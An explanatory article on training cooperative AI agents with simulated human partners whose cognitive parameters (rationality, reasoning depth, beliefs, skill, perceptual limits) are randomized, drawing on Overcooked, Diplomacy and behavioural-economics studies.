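# Randomizing the parameters of simulated human partners to prepare AI agents for individual differences

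## What does it mean to randomize a simulated human partner?

Randomizing the parameters of simulated human partners is a way of training an AI agent to work with people it has never met. The agent practises with a simulated partner, a program that plays the human's part using a cognitive model, which is a set of rules for how a person plans and chooses. The model's partner parameters (written θ) are numbers that set how reliably the partner picks good options, how far ahead it plans, what it initially believes and how skilled it is. Each new partner gets randomly chosen values. Training with many different simulated people is meant to help the agent cope with a real one. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers vary the physics of a simulator so that a controller trained in it will work on a real machine.

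### Working with a stranger

Researchers call the underlying problem zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to cooperate with a new partner from their first meeting. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, distinguish it from ad hoc teamwork, an older problem in which the agent learns about its teammates as they play. In their strict version, the partner is another artificial agent that was also built to cooperate with strangers. Later work uses the term more loosely to include cooperation with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, have in mind a household robot that can help many different people in many different homes, which is well beyond current agents.

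Agents practise with simulated partners because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a reward signal, needs far more play than real people can provide. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues used ran about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded about 18,000 steps of people playing together in each of their game layouts, which that simulator could run in 0.6 seconds. Data on individuals are scarcer still. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, considered modelling each recorded player separately but could not get enough play from any one person.

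In self-play, an agent trains without human partners by controlling both players and playing with a copy of itself. This method produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it can fail to prepare an agent to cooperate with others, because the copy shares every arbitrary habit that the agent has picked up. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so two strangers who each pick one of them match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both picked the tenth. In the experiment, self-play agents never settled on the 0.9 lever. Each agent and its copy settled on a 1-point lever by convention, a rule that works only because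 both sides follow it. These agents scored 1.0 in training, then failed to coordinate with self-play agents from other training runs.

Most studies of the problem use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers. Carroll and colleagues built the research version, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns both players 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks collide, and another is divided so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.

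In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used the game to compare agents trained only with other agents against an agent trained with a model of human play. They built the model by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. Given a situation in the kitchen, the model outputs the probability that a person would take each of the six actions. They then used reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to this clone, which is the policy with the highest expected return when partnered with it. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) In tests, a second clone, built from separate recordings, stood in for an unfamiliar human. The self-play agents scored very well with themselves but drastically worse with the second clone, and the agent trained with the first clone did much better with it. The pattern was weaker with 60 real people,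 each of whom played with only one type of agent. The clone-trained agent came out ahead in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in two.

The failures were much like those in the lever game. In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if all traffic would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

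Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The clone behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to a wider variety of situations, not by resembling people. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. They also proposed training with many human models at once, which they called "a variant of domain randomization". Each model would not have to be accurate, as long as the models together covered the range of human behaviour.

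Later results have complicated the case against self-play. Zhang and colleagues credit Jha and colleagues with showing that self-play agents can generalize to human partners if training varies the kitchen but not the partner. An agent trained on thousands of layouts is less likely to learn habits that suit only one of them, though some habits remain. In a simple foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, Zhang and colleagues found that self-play across varied environments earned about half as much as training that varied both environments and partners. The combined method also scored highest when agents played Overcooked with 73 people.

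### Domain randomization in robotics

Domain randomization means training one policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator so that it works outside the simulator. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early use in vision, a system that learned from simulated images to locate objects on a table. For each image, the simulator changed the textures of the table, floor and robot, the camera position, the number of lights and the clutter on the table, so that the network could not learn to depend on any of them.

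In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics, training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. No simulator gets every mass and friction coefficient right, and a policy trained in a single simulator tends to exploit that simulator's errors. So they drew new values for 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most stayed fixed for a whole practice episode, but sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step, as they do on a real robot. The policy performed about as well on the physical arm as in simulation, though it had never trained on the physical arm.

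The objective is short:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[\,J(\pi,\theta)\,\big]$$

Here π is the policy, θ is one setting of the simulator's parameters, and J(π, θ) is the return, the policy's expected total reward under that setting. The sampling distribution p(θ) determines which settings are drawn and how often. Training searches for the single policy with the highest average return over those settings. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still states the method in this form. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a policy trained this way will be able to perform on the real system if the randomized range includes that system's true parameters.

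*AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the method from robots to language-model agents that use software tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, and faulty motors with temporary service errors.

### Putting a partner in place of the physics

The same objective works for partners because, from the agent's side, whatever the partner does is just part of what happens next. Write s for the situation in the game, a for the agent's action and b for the partner's, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the rules of the game, the probability that situation s′ follows. If a partner with parameters θ picks b with probability π_θ(b | s), the agent faces a world with these rules:

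$$T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Training now randomizes the partner's parameters instead of friction. Any single-agent learning method works without changes. Knott and colleagues train agents this way and describe their populations of simulated cooks as a domain randomization technique. The training loop runs as follows.

1. **Draw θ.** Before each game the program draws a set of values from p(θ). One draw might give a cook who plans two tasks ahead, stands idle one step in five and has a middling rationality parameter β. (At β = 0 a partner chooses at random, and at large values it nearly always takes the best option.)
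2. **Build the partner.** The cognitive model turns those values into a policy. The cook that Knott and colleagues designed lists the jobs open in the kitchen, picks one, and then picks a movement towards it. Some parameters act on the choice of job and others on the movement.
3. **Play an episode.** Agent and partner play a full game. The agent sees what its partner does, but it never sees θ.
4. **Update the agent.** The learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The partner learns nothing. Peng and colleagues gave the true parameters to the part of their learner that estimates how well an episode is going, which has no role after training, and withheld them from the policy itself. A designer of simulated partners can do the same.
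5. **Repeat** with a new draw.

In one variation, Knott and colleagues fixed a pool of partners in advance and picked one at random for each game. The partners can also be much simpler than a planning cook. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), each partner combines two small trained networks, one for placing ingredients and one for serving. The experimenters varied how often each network could act. In another experiment, they varied the chance of a random action, which might be 5% for a competent partner and 95% for an incompetent one.

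If training succeeds, this loop produces a best response to the whole population, which need not be a best response to any one member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of simulated partners circle the kitchen clockwise and 30% go the other way. An agent that always goes clockwise delivers 10 soups with the first kind and 2 with the second, or 7.6 on average. An agent that always gives way delivers 8 with everyone, so training favors it. If the split is 90 to 10, the clockwise agent averages 9.2 and training favors that one instead. An agent with memory could outperform both by observing which way its partner sets off. Peng and colleagues and Knott and colleagues both gave their policies memory for this sort of reason.

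### Why a person is harder to vary than friction

Unlike a puck, a partner has aims of its own, which limits how freely a designer can vary it. Knott and colleagues point out that a population of partners that act at random is diverse, but is unlikely to teach an agent to work with people unless the population is extremely large. Choosing partners to be as difficult as possible is no better, because such a partner could stand in front of the serving area for the whole game and leave the agent with no reward to learn from. However they vary, the partners have to be recognizably trying to make soup, and a cognitive model is one way to keep them doing so.

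People also adapt to their partners. Carroll and colleagues saw participants work out the self-play agent's fixed delivery route during a game and step out of its way. They suspected that this was why the agent did less badly with real people than with the clone, which could not adapt. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that, in its own Overcooked studies, human pairs scored higher from one episode to the next as they built up a shared strategy. People paired with an AI tended to take over the delivery of dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no observable change in the team's performance. A simulated partner with fixed parameters does not adapt in these ways unless its designer builds learning into the model. Training with such partners gives an agent practice in adjusting to others but does not reward it for being easy to adjust to.

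Adaptation also affects how often the simulation should redraw a partner's parameters. *Physical AI* advises engineers to redraw each parameter on the timescale at which it varies, such as once per episode for an object's mass and at every reading for sensor noise. The right timescales for human parameters are less clear. Planning depth may be stable for an afternoon and a lapse of attention may last a second, while skill at a new game improves throughout the session.

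Human parameters are also harder to measure than physical ones. An engineer who doubts the simulated friction can test the real object. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls while opening an office drawer. Pulling the drawer with a force-sensing gripper reveals a damper that the simulation lacked, and the engineers add it. No instrument measures β in this way, so researchers have to infer it from choices, and the same choice can have several causes. A cook who walks past the nearest pot may be careless, may be planning only one step ahead, or may believe that the pot is full. Physical systems can be ambiguous too, since different combinations of payload and motor strength can produce nearly the same motion, but a well-chosen extra test can usually separate them. Even skill is hard to measure in advance. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents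 generally scored lower with 40 human participants than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to how much the participants' experience with Overcooked varied.

### Two other ways to get varied partners

Simulated partners can also vary in ways other than their cognitive parameters, and in Overcooked research they more often do. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents fictitious co-play, which uses saved copies of self-play agents as partners. The team trained 32 such agents from different random starting points and kept three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the network at half its final score, and the finished one. The different starting points lead to different conventions, and the checkpoints provide a range of skill. A new agent then learned a best response to the 96 frozen partners. With 114 human participants,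 it scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a behaviour clone. This gives some support to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted, that variety can matter more than likeness to people. Without the checkpoints, average deliveries with a behaviour clone of a human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. But this pool has no parameter for planning depth or belief, and a half-trained network may not make the same mistakes as a human beginner.

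*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents GAMMA, a method that learns simulated partners from records of play. A generative model compresses styles of play into a short list of numbers, z, and can then produce a partner's actions from any value of z. Training draws a new z for each episode and improves the agent by reinforcement learning, so the objective has the same form as before, with z in place of θ. Unlike in a cognitive model, nobody decides beforehand what each number in z represents, so a designer who wants a partner with a particular false belief has no obvious number to change. The available styles also depend on the play used to train the generative model. Both GAMMA and fictitious co-play are still standard comparisons, for instance in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026).

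## Which features of a mind are varied, and what does each one change?

Each parameter in a cognitive model has a known meaning and produces its own kind of mistake, so practice with one kind of mistake may not prepare an agent for another.

### Rationality

Most models of imperfect choice start from the Boltzmann rule, which gives the rationality parameter β its exact meaning:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}$$

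V(a) is the total reward the partner can expect if it chooses option a, and the denominator adds up the same term for every option so that the probabilities sum to 1. Game theorists call this the logit quantal response. If one of two options is worth one unit more, a partner with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, compared with 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5, so raising β further changes little.

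Under this rule, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The partner with β = 1 picks the worse of two actions 27% of the time when their values differ by one unit, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by five. Only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer counts a delivered soup as 20 points instead of 1, a partner with β = 1 becomes a nearly perfect cook.

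Giving each person a single β is a simplification, because people act more rationally in some situations than in others. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) analyzes records of 45 people who each walked across 16 small grids to a workstation while a software agent fetched them a tool. For each position on the grids, the paper counts how often people took a step along a shortest path. They nearly always did in about 60% of the 399 positions that anyone visited. They did so between half and nine-tenths of the time in about 30%, and hardly ever in about 10%, though most positions in this last group had only one visitor. The paper pools everyone's steps, so its figures show that rationality changes with the situation, but not how much it differs between people. To account for the situation, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024)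 replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the situation s.

### Reasoning depth

The Boltzmann rule describes someone who knows the value of every option but chooses unreliably. Many human mistakes happen because the person never worked out those values. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. If the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out without getting longer, the person goes for the blue one instead. No setting of β reproduces this switch, because the true values of the two stars have not changed.

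Their alternative is to limit the search itself. With a planning horizon of h, the partner considers every sequence of h moves, makes a rough guess V̂ at how promising the final position is, and rates each first move by the best position it can lead to:

$$Q_h(a)=\max_{\text{sequences of } h \text{ moves starting with } a}\ \hat V(\text{final position})$$

A partner with h = 1 can walk into a dead end because the dead end lies close to an exit, while one with h = 20 usually searches far enough ahead to avoid it. The team simulated walkers with horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, then fitted the search model and the Boltzmann model to their paths. The search model predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves and the Boltzmann model 20%. The fitted β was about the same for all five walkers, so it could not be used to tell their horizons apart. This test favoured the search model because that model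 had generated the data. On records of real people playing chess and describing colours to each other, the search model did as well as the Boltzmann model or better, and the budgets it inferred correlated with the players' skill. A partner can have both kinds of limit, as Knott and colleagues' simulated cook does.

Depth can also mean the number of steps in a player's reasoning about what the other player will do. In level-k theory, a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) adapts this to cooperation. A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without talking, and try to rescue as many people as possible together. The level-1 player learns which rooms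 lead to more rescues and ignores its colleague. The level-2 player predicts where a level-1 colleague will go and then picks the room that is best for the team.

In simulations, a level-1 player and a level-2 player did better together than two players of the same level, especially when the best plan was to split up. Two level-1 players are liable to choose the same attractive room. Two level-2 players can each expect the other to take that room, so both avoid it. A higher level is therefore not always better, unlike a higher β. An agent has to anticipate what a level-1 partner will do, but it may help a level-2 partner most by being predictable.

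### Beliefs, impatience and habits

A partner can reason perfectly and still act badly because it has false beliefs about the task. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) simulate people who each find the best plan for their own version of the task, with parameters that control how that version differs from the real one. In one of their grid worlds, every move has a 10% chance of failing, but the simulated person believes the chance is 0.1 + 2ε for diagonal moves and 0.1 + ε for the rest. At ε = 0.45, this person is certain that diagonal moves fail and has no reason to make one. Psychologists see similar behavior in people who avoid harmless actions because they exaggerate the risk.

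A person can also have false beliefs about the quality of the evidence. In another example from the paper, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. A person who wrongly thinks the rover's sensor is poor wants to drive up to each rock before trusting a reading, although readings from the starting point would be good enough. This person makes the same detour every time, unlike a careless person, whose errors vary from trip to trip. An observer might still mistake the detour for carelessness and infer a low β.

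Impatience changes how the partner weighs later rewards. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps away by a factor such as 0.95ᵗ. Under that rule the choice between two future rewards never changes as both come closer. People's choices do change, and a hyperbolic discount captures this better:

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+\gamma t}$$

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and a healthy meal three steps further on is worth 10 (the numbers are invented). With γ = 2, a person prefers the meal when the doughnut is more than four steps away and the doughnut when it is closer than that. With γ = 0.1, the person prefers the meal at every distance. In a similar simulated town, Çelikok and colleagues found that people with γ of 2.0 or more gave in to the doughnut shop on the way, while those with γ of 0.5 or less went straight to the vegan restaurant. Everyone above 2.0 took the same route, so fifty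 different draws from that part of the range would have given the agent fifty partners who behaved identically.

Partners can also differ in memory, which lets a partner's behaviour change while its parameters stay fixed. The players that Seow and colleagues simulate judge a room by averaging the outcomes they remember from similar rooms, and a decay parameter d controls how fast old outcomes lose weight. At the default d = 0.5, an outcome from the last trial counts about 26 times as much as one from ten trials ago, other things being equal. Halving d lowers the ratio to about 5, so the partner needs several bad results to change its mind instead of one.

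The same study has some evidence that people differ in parameters like these. With default parameters, the level-1 model matched at most 65% of the choices of its 194 participants. Fitting five parameters to each person separately (the decay rate, a temperature and the importance of three features of a room) raised this to 80%. The researchers fitted and scored the model on the same choices, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

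The simplest bias is a habit, which is a tendency to favor some actions regardless of their value. A designer can add a habit to the Boltzmann rule by multiplying each option's term by a separate weight, so that a cook who likes fetching onions fetches them a little too often. If the weights are taken from records of real play, the same formula models skill.

### Skill

Skill can vary without a cognitive model, as it does among the saved checkpoints of fictitious co-play, which Zhang and colleagues also use. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes each Overcooked partner by a list of ten abilities and switches some of them off, so that one partner cannot pick up vegetables and another cannot chop or deliver. These partners plan well with the abilities they have, so they need a teammate to do the jobs they cannot. A clumsy partner instead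 needs a teammate who can cope with errors in every task.

A third approach starts from ordinary human play and improves on it by an adjustable amount:

$$P(a)\ \propto\ \text{anchor}(a)\; e^{V(a)/\lambda}$$

The anchor is a behaviour clone, and anchor(a) is the probability it gives to action a. The formula comes from maximizing expected value minus a penalty for differing from the anchor. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, if people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rarer move is better by one unit, then at λ = 10 the partner plays the better move with probability 0.22, only slightly more often than people do. At λ = 1 the probability is 0.40, and at λ = 0.1 it is 0.9998.

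If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this rule becomes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. The two rules differ most for weak players. A partner with β near 0 presses keys at random, while a partner with a very large λ makes the mistakes that people commonly make. But no value of λ produces a partner who often makes mistakes that the anchor rarely makes, so to simulate beginners the designer needs an anchor trained on beginners.

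There is evidence from chess that stronger players behave as if they had a lower λ. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) took programs that imitate players of a given rating and added a search for better moves, with a setting that works much like λ. The best setting raised the share of moves predicted correctly only slightly, from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900. For the stronger players, the best setting held the search less closely to imitation.

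*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces distributional-lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), which samples λ from a probability distribution. Each value of λ stands for a type of player. The earlier method, piKL, used one λ for everybody. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and can rarely win without a rival's help. In the no-press version they may not talk, so they signal their intentions through moves.

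During play, after the opening turn, the types were λ = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, all equally likely. The values are small because scores in the game run from 0 to 1. For a move that adds one hundredth to the final score, the first three have the same effect as λ = 10, 1 and 0.1 in the example above. On each turn the agent calculates how everyone is likely to move by simulating many rounds of choices, with a new λ drawn for every player in each round. This prepares it for players of mixed ability. It then makes its own move with λ = 0.0001, which keeps its play close to its best.

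In the 2022 paper's tournament, one AI agent played with six anonymous people in each of 200 games, with 62 people taking part in all. An equal share of the score would have been 14%. Two versions of the DiL-piKL agent, called Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% over 50 games each and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13%. A best response to the behaviour clone averaged 23%, which was too close to Diplodocus to distinguish given standard errors of 4 points. The gap was clearer in games among AI agents, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and the best response to the clone scored 18%. The best-response agent had trained only against pure imitators, so the comparison gives some support to sampling several types, although the two agents' own λ in training also differed. The search-budget model followed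 a year later and puts a distribution over planning effort instead of λ.

### Sensory and motor limits

Perceptual and motor limits matter in a real-time game, where a partner can know exactly what to do and still do it late, but they would change nothing in a turn-based game. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes partners with these limits for a game in which two players land a spacecraft, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The partner sees the craft as it was about a tenth of a second ago, and its commands take time to reach the controls. It must also hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds, about the shortest press a person can make. As a result, it tends to keep correcting a tilt that has already gone, and it cannot make very small corrections.

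The partner also misses small changes. By Weber's law, the smallest change that a person notices is a fixed proportion w of what was there before. In the simulation, the partner registers a new speed v only when

$$|v-v_{\text{last}}|\ \ge\ w\,|v_{\text{last}}|$$

where v_last is the speed it last noticed. With w = 0.07, a craft last seen moving at speed 1 has to reach 1.07 or drop to 0.93 before the partner notices any change. With w = 0.11 the limits are 1.11 and 0.89. A slow drift does not escape the partner for ever, because the comparison is always with the last speed noticed and the difference builds up. At low speeds the researchers add a minimum threshold, since a pure proportion would give the partner superhuman eyesight just before landing.

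Unlike β, these limits can be measured directly, and psychologists have published figures for many of them. But varying them takes more computing time. Once a program has calculated the value of each option, it can change β without further training. To vary the limits, Simmons and colleagues trained each partner from scratch with its limits in place, so that it learned to play as well as they allow. A training run took 8 to 12 hours.

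### Traits and momentary noise

The effect of varying any parameter depends on when the program draws its value. Suppose that half the partners have β = 0.5 and half have β = 5. Between two options one unit apart, the first kind picks the better one 62% of the time and the second kind 99%, so a partner whose β is unknown does so 81% of the time. Then the agent sees its partner pick the worse option. If each partner keeps its β for the whole episode, there is a 98% chance that this partner has β = 0.5, and the probability that it picks the better option next time falls to 63%. If the program draws a new β before every choice, the agent learns nothing from the mistake that helps it predict the next choice, and the probability is still 81%.

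The same holds for any parameter. With a fresh, independent draw at every step, each partner follows the same averaged policy:

$$\bar\pi(b\mid s)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\pi_\theta(b\mid s)$$

Simulated partners differ as individuals only if some of their traits persist. If their parameters are redrawn at every step, the agent is in effect always training with the same erratic partner, however wide the sampling distribution is, and remembering what the partner did earlier doesn't help the agent predict what it will do next.

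Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make this criticism of the Boltzmann rule itself. Their example is a commuter who can take three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. For four days the commuter takes route A. The rule treats each of these choices as a separate slip and still predicts route B for the fifth day. Most people watching would predict A, since people tend to repeat themselves, whether from muscle memory, a consistent bias or limited thinking time. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential rule once, to the choice of a whole policy:

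$$P(\pi)\ \propto\ e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

J(π) is the policy's expected return. Better policies are still more likely, but a person who draws a policy with an odd habit keeps that habit. A neural network turns a short list of random numbers into a policy. In a small world where the player carries apples around an obstacle, one of these numbers came to control the player's route on the way out, and another controlled the route back. After watching a few moves, the model could predict the player's later trips. In Overcooked, this model predicted real people's actions far better than the Boltzmann rule did, and about as well as a behaviour clone that needed much more human data.

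Some models vary a feature both between partners and from one decision to the next. Simmons and colleagues give each partner its own average delays for the whole game and draw the individual delays at random around those averages. In the search-budget model of Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, each person draws a new budget for each decision from their own distribution. Bakhtin and colleagues describe each λ as a type of player, but after the opening their Diplomacy agent gives all four types equal weight on every turn, regardless of how a player has behaved so far.

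Drawing β once per episode still misses some differences between people. It sets how often a partner makes mistakes, but two cooks with the same β and the same value estimates are equally likely to make any particular mistake. To simulate one cook who always uses the left-hand pot and another who always uses the right, the model must also include a lasting habit or belief.

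## How are the ranges and the sampling distribution chosen?

After choosing which parameters to vary, a designer needs a sampling distribution for them. It can come from published psychology, recordings of play, the designer's judgment, or a procedure that adjusts it during training. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

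### Even parameters, uneven behaviour

The cheapest method is to draw each parameter uniformly from all the values the program accepts. This needs no data about people, but evenly spread parameters can produce very unevenly spread behaviour. Suppose β is uniform on 1 to 20 and two options differ in value by one unit. A partner picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which reaches 95% at β = ln 19, or about 2.94. The share of partners below that point is

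$$\frac{\ln 19-1}{20-1}\approx 0.10$$

About 90% of partners choose the better option at least 95% of the time, and 81% choose it more than 99% of the time. An agent trained on this population would mostly practise with near-perfect partners.

Spacing the draws differently over the same range changes the population completely:

| How the program draws β between 1 and 20 | Partners who pick the better option less than 95% of the time | 95% to 99% | More than 99% |
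|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in β | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Uniform in the logarithm of β | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Uniform in the probability of picking the better option | 81% | 15% | 4% |

The last row is even only when the options are one unit apart. If they differ by a tenth of a unit, the most reliable partner in this range picks the better option 88% of the time, so no partner reaches 95%. Before training, a designer can check how evenly behaviour is spread by running a few hundred sampled partners through typical situations and counting their choices.

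### Published measurements

Simmons and colleagues took their ranges for perceptual and motor limits from psychologists' published figures. The best-documented reasoning parameter is the number of steps people think ahead about each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated it from dozens of experiments. In their model, a player who does k steps of thinking makes the best reply to a mixture of players who do fewer steps, whereas in level-k theory the player expects everyone else to be exactly one level below. The share of people who do k steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

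$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

At τ = 1.5, the value they suggest for new games, 22% of people do no steps, 33% do one, 25% do two, 13% do three and 7% do more. Drawing depth uniformly from 0 to 5 would put half of the partners at three steps or more, compared with 19% under this distribution. The Poisson shape is an assumption, but letting the shares of players at up to seven steps vary freely improved the fit by less than 1% in four of the five data sets the team examined.

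The average depends heavily on who is playing. Much of the evidence comes from the "beauty contest", a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners who expect the same of everyone else would all pick 0. Some of the estimates were:

| Players | Sample size | Estimated τ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
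| German students | 66 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| US high school students | 52 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Newspaper readers who chose to enter | 7,884 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 4.7 |

In a related game, the estimate roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person per round, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Each of these estimates is an average for a whole group in one game, so that interval is much narrower than the range of depth among individuals, who vary within a group from no steps to four or five.

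Group averages also don't show whether depth is a lasting trait of a person, as it must be if the program draws it once per partner. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played four "undercutting" games, where the aim is usually to pick the number just below the opponent's, and six guessing games, where the aim is to come close to a set multiple of the opponent's number. The levels indicated by the students' choices were moderately stable across the undercutting games but showed no stability across the guessing games. The share of students who looked like level-0 players was 1% in one guessing game and 43% in another. Students' levels in one family of games also did not correlate with their levels in the other, and even the ranking of two students did not carry over between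 families.

The level-k model fitted the guessing games poorly. Only 14% of choices exactly matched the prediction for some level, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment that used longer instructions and a comprehension test. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the setting determines which one they use. If so, using a distribution of reasoning depths from economics experiments in a cooking game would be risky. Measuring depth in the game the agent will play, or in a very similar one, would be safer.

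Studies of language offer better evidence for lasting types. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, showed people three figures and a message meant to pick out one of them. In an easy case, the message is "red hat", and both a robot and a green monster are wearing one. The sender could have said "green monster" but had no word for "robot", so a listener who thinks about the sender's options will choose the robot. A literal listener chooses between the two at random. Harder cases need one more step of reasoning. A model with a mix of literal and more sophisticated types predicted the data better than one in which everyone reasoned alike, especially for listeners.

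*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports individual results for 51 listeners, who on average chose the intended figure in 77% of the easy cases and 57% of the hard ones. But within each kind of case, most individuals either chose at random or picked the intended figure at least 75% of the time. A simulated listener built to match the 57% average would therefore resemble few of the real ones. A separate experiment on how people draw inferences from language, reported in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), also found some people who were consistently literal, some who were consistently pragmatic, and some who were inconsistent.

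The evidence that people differ in rationality is weaker than one might expect. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) had 74 students at two California universities play 17 small games. They compared a model in which everyone shares one rationality parameter with a model in which it varies uniformly over a fitted range. The second model did not fit significantly better in any single game. It did when all the games were pooled, but the log-likelihood improved by less than 1%. The range fitted to the pooled data was 0 to 0.24 per point of payoff. If two options differ by 10 points, people in that range pick the better one between 50% and 92% of the time, which is a large difference for such a small gain in fit. The analysis used group totals for each choice rather than each student's choices, so it was poorly suited to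 detecting stable differences. Variation mattered more when the researchers also assumed that players underestimate each other. *Homogeneity Bias* cites an experiment from 2000 that did find unequal rationality parameters in two-player games.

When a language model plays the human, raising its temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, adds only momentary noise, so designers still need agents that really differ to represent the differences between people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with six sizes of an older family of open models, Qwen 2.5. In the beauty contest, people's guesses form several clusters, which correspond to different depths of reasoning. Each model's guesses gathered around one or two numbers, and a higher temperature widened a peak without adding guesses at other depths. The largest model guessed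 almost exactly 44.44 at every temperature. On a measure of relative spread, a single configuration scored 0.109, a pool of different configurations scored 0.179, and people scored 0.200.

### Fitting recorded play

If recordings exist of people playing the actual game, the designer can fit the model to them. The crudest approach is to fit one set of parameters to everybody's choices together, which gives no spread and can also get the average wrong. For example, in the earlier population, half the partners have β = 0.5 and half have β = 5. Together they pick the better of two options one unit apart 81% of the time, and a single β of about 1.4 reproduces that. For options three units apart, the single β predicts mistakes about 1% of the time, but the actual rate is 9% because the partners with β = 0.5 still get 18% of these choices wrong.

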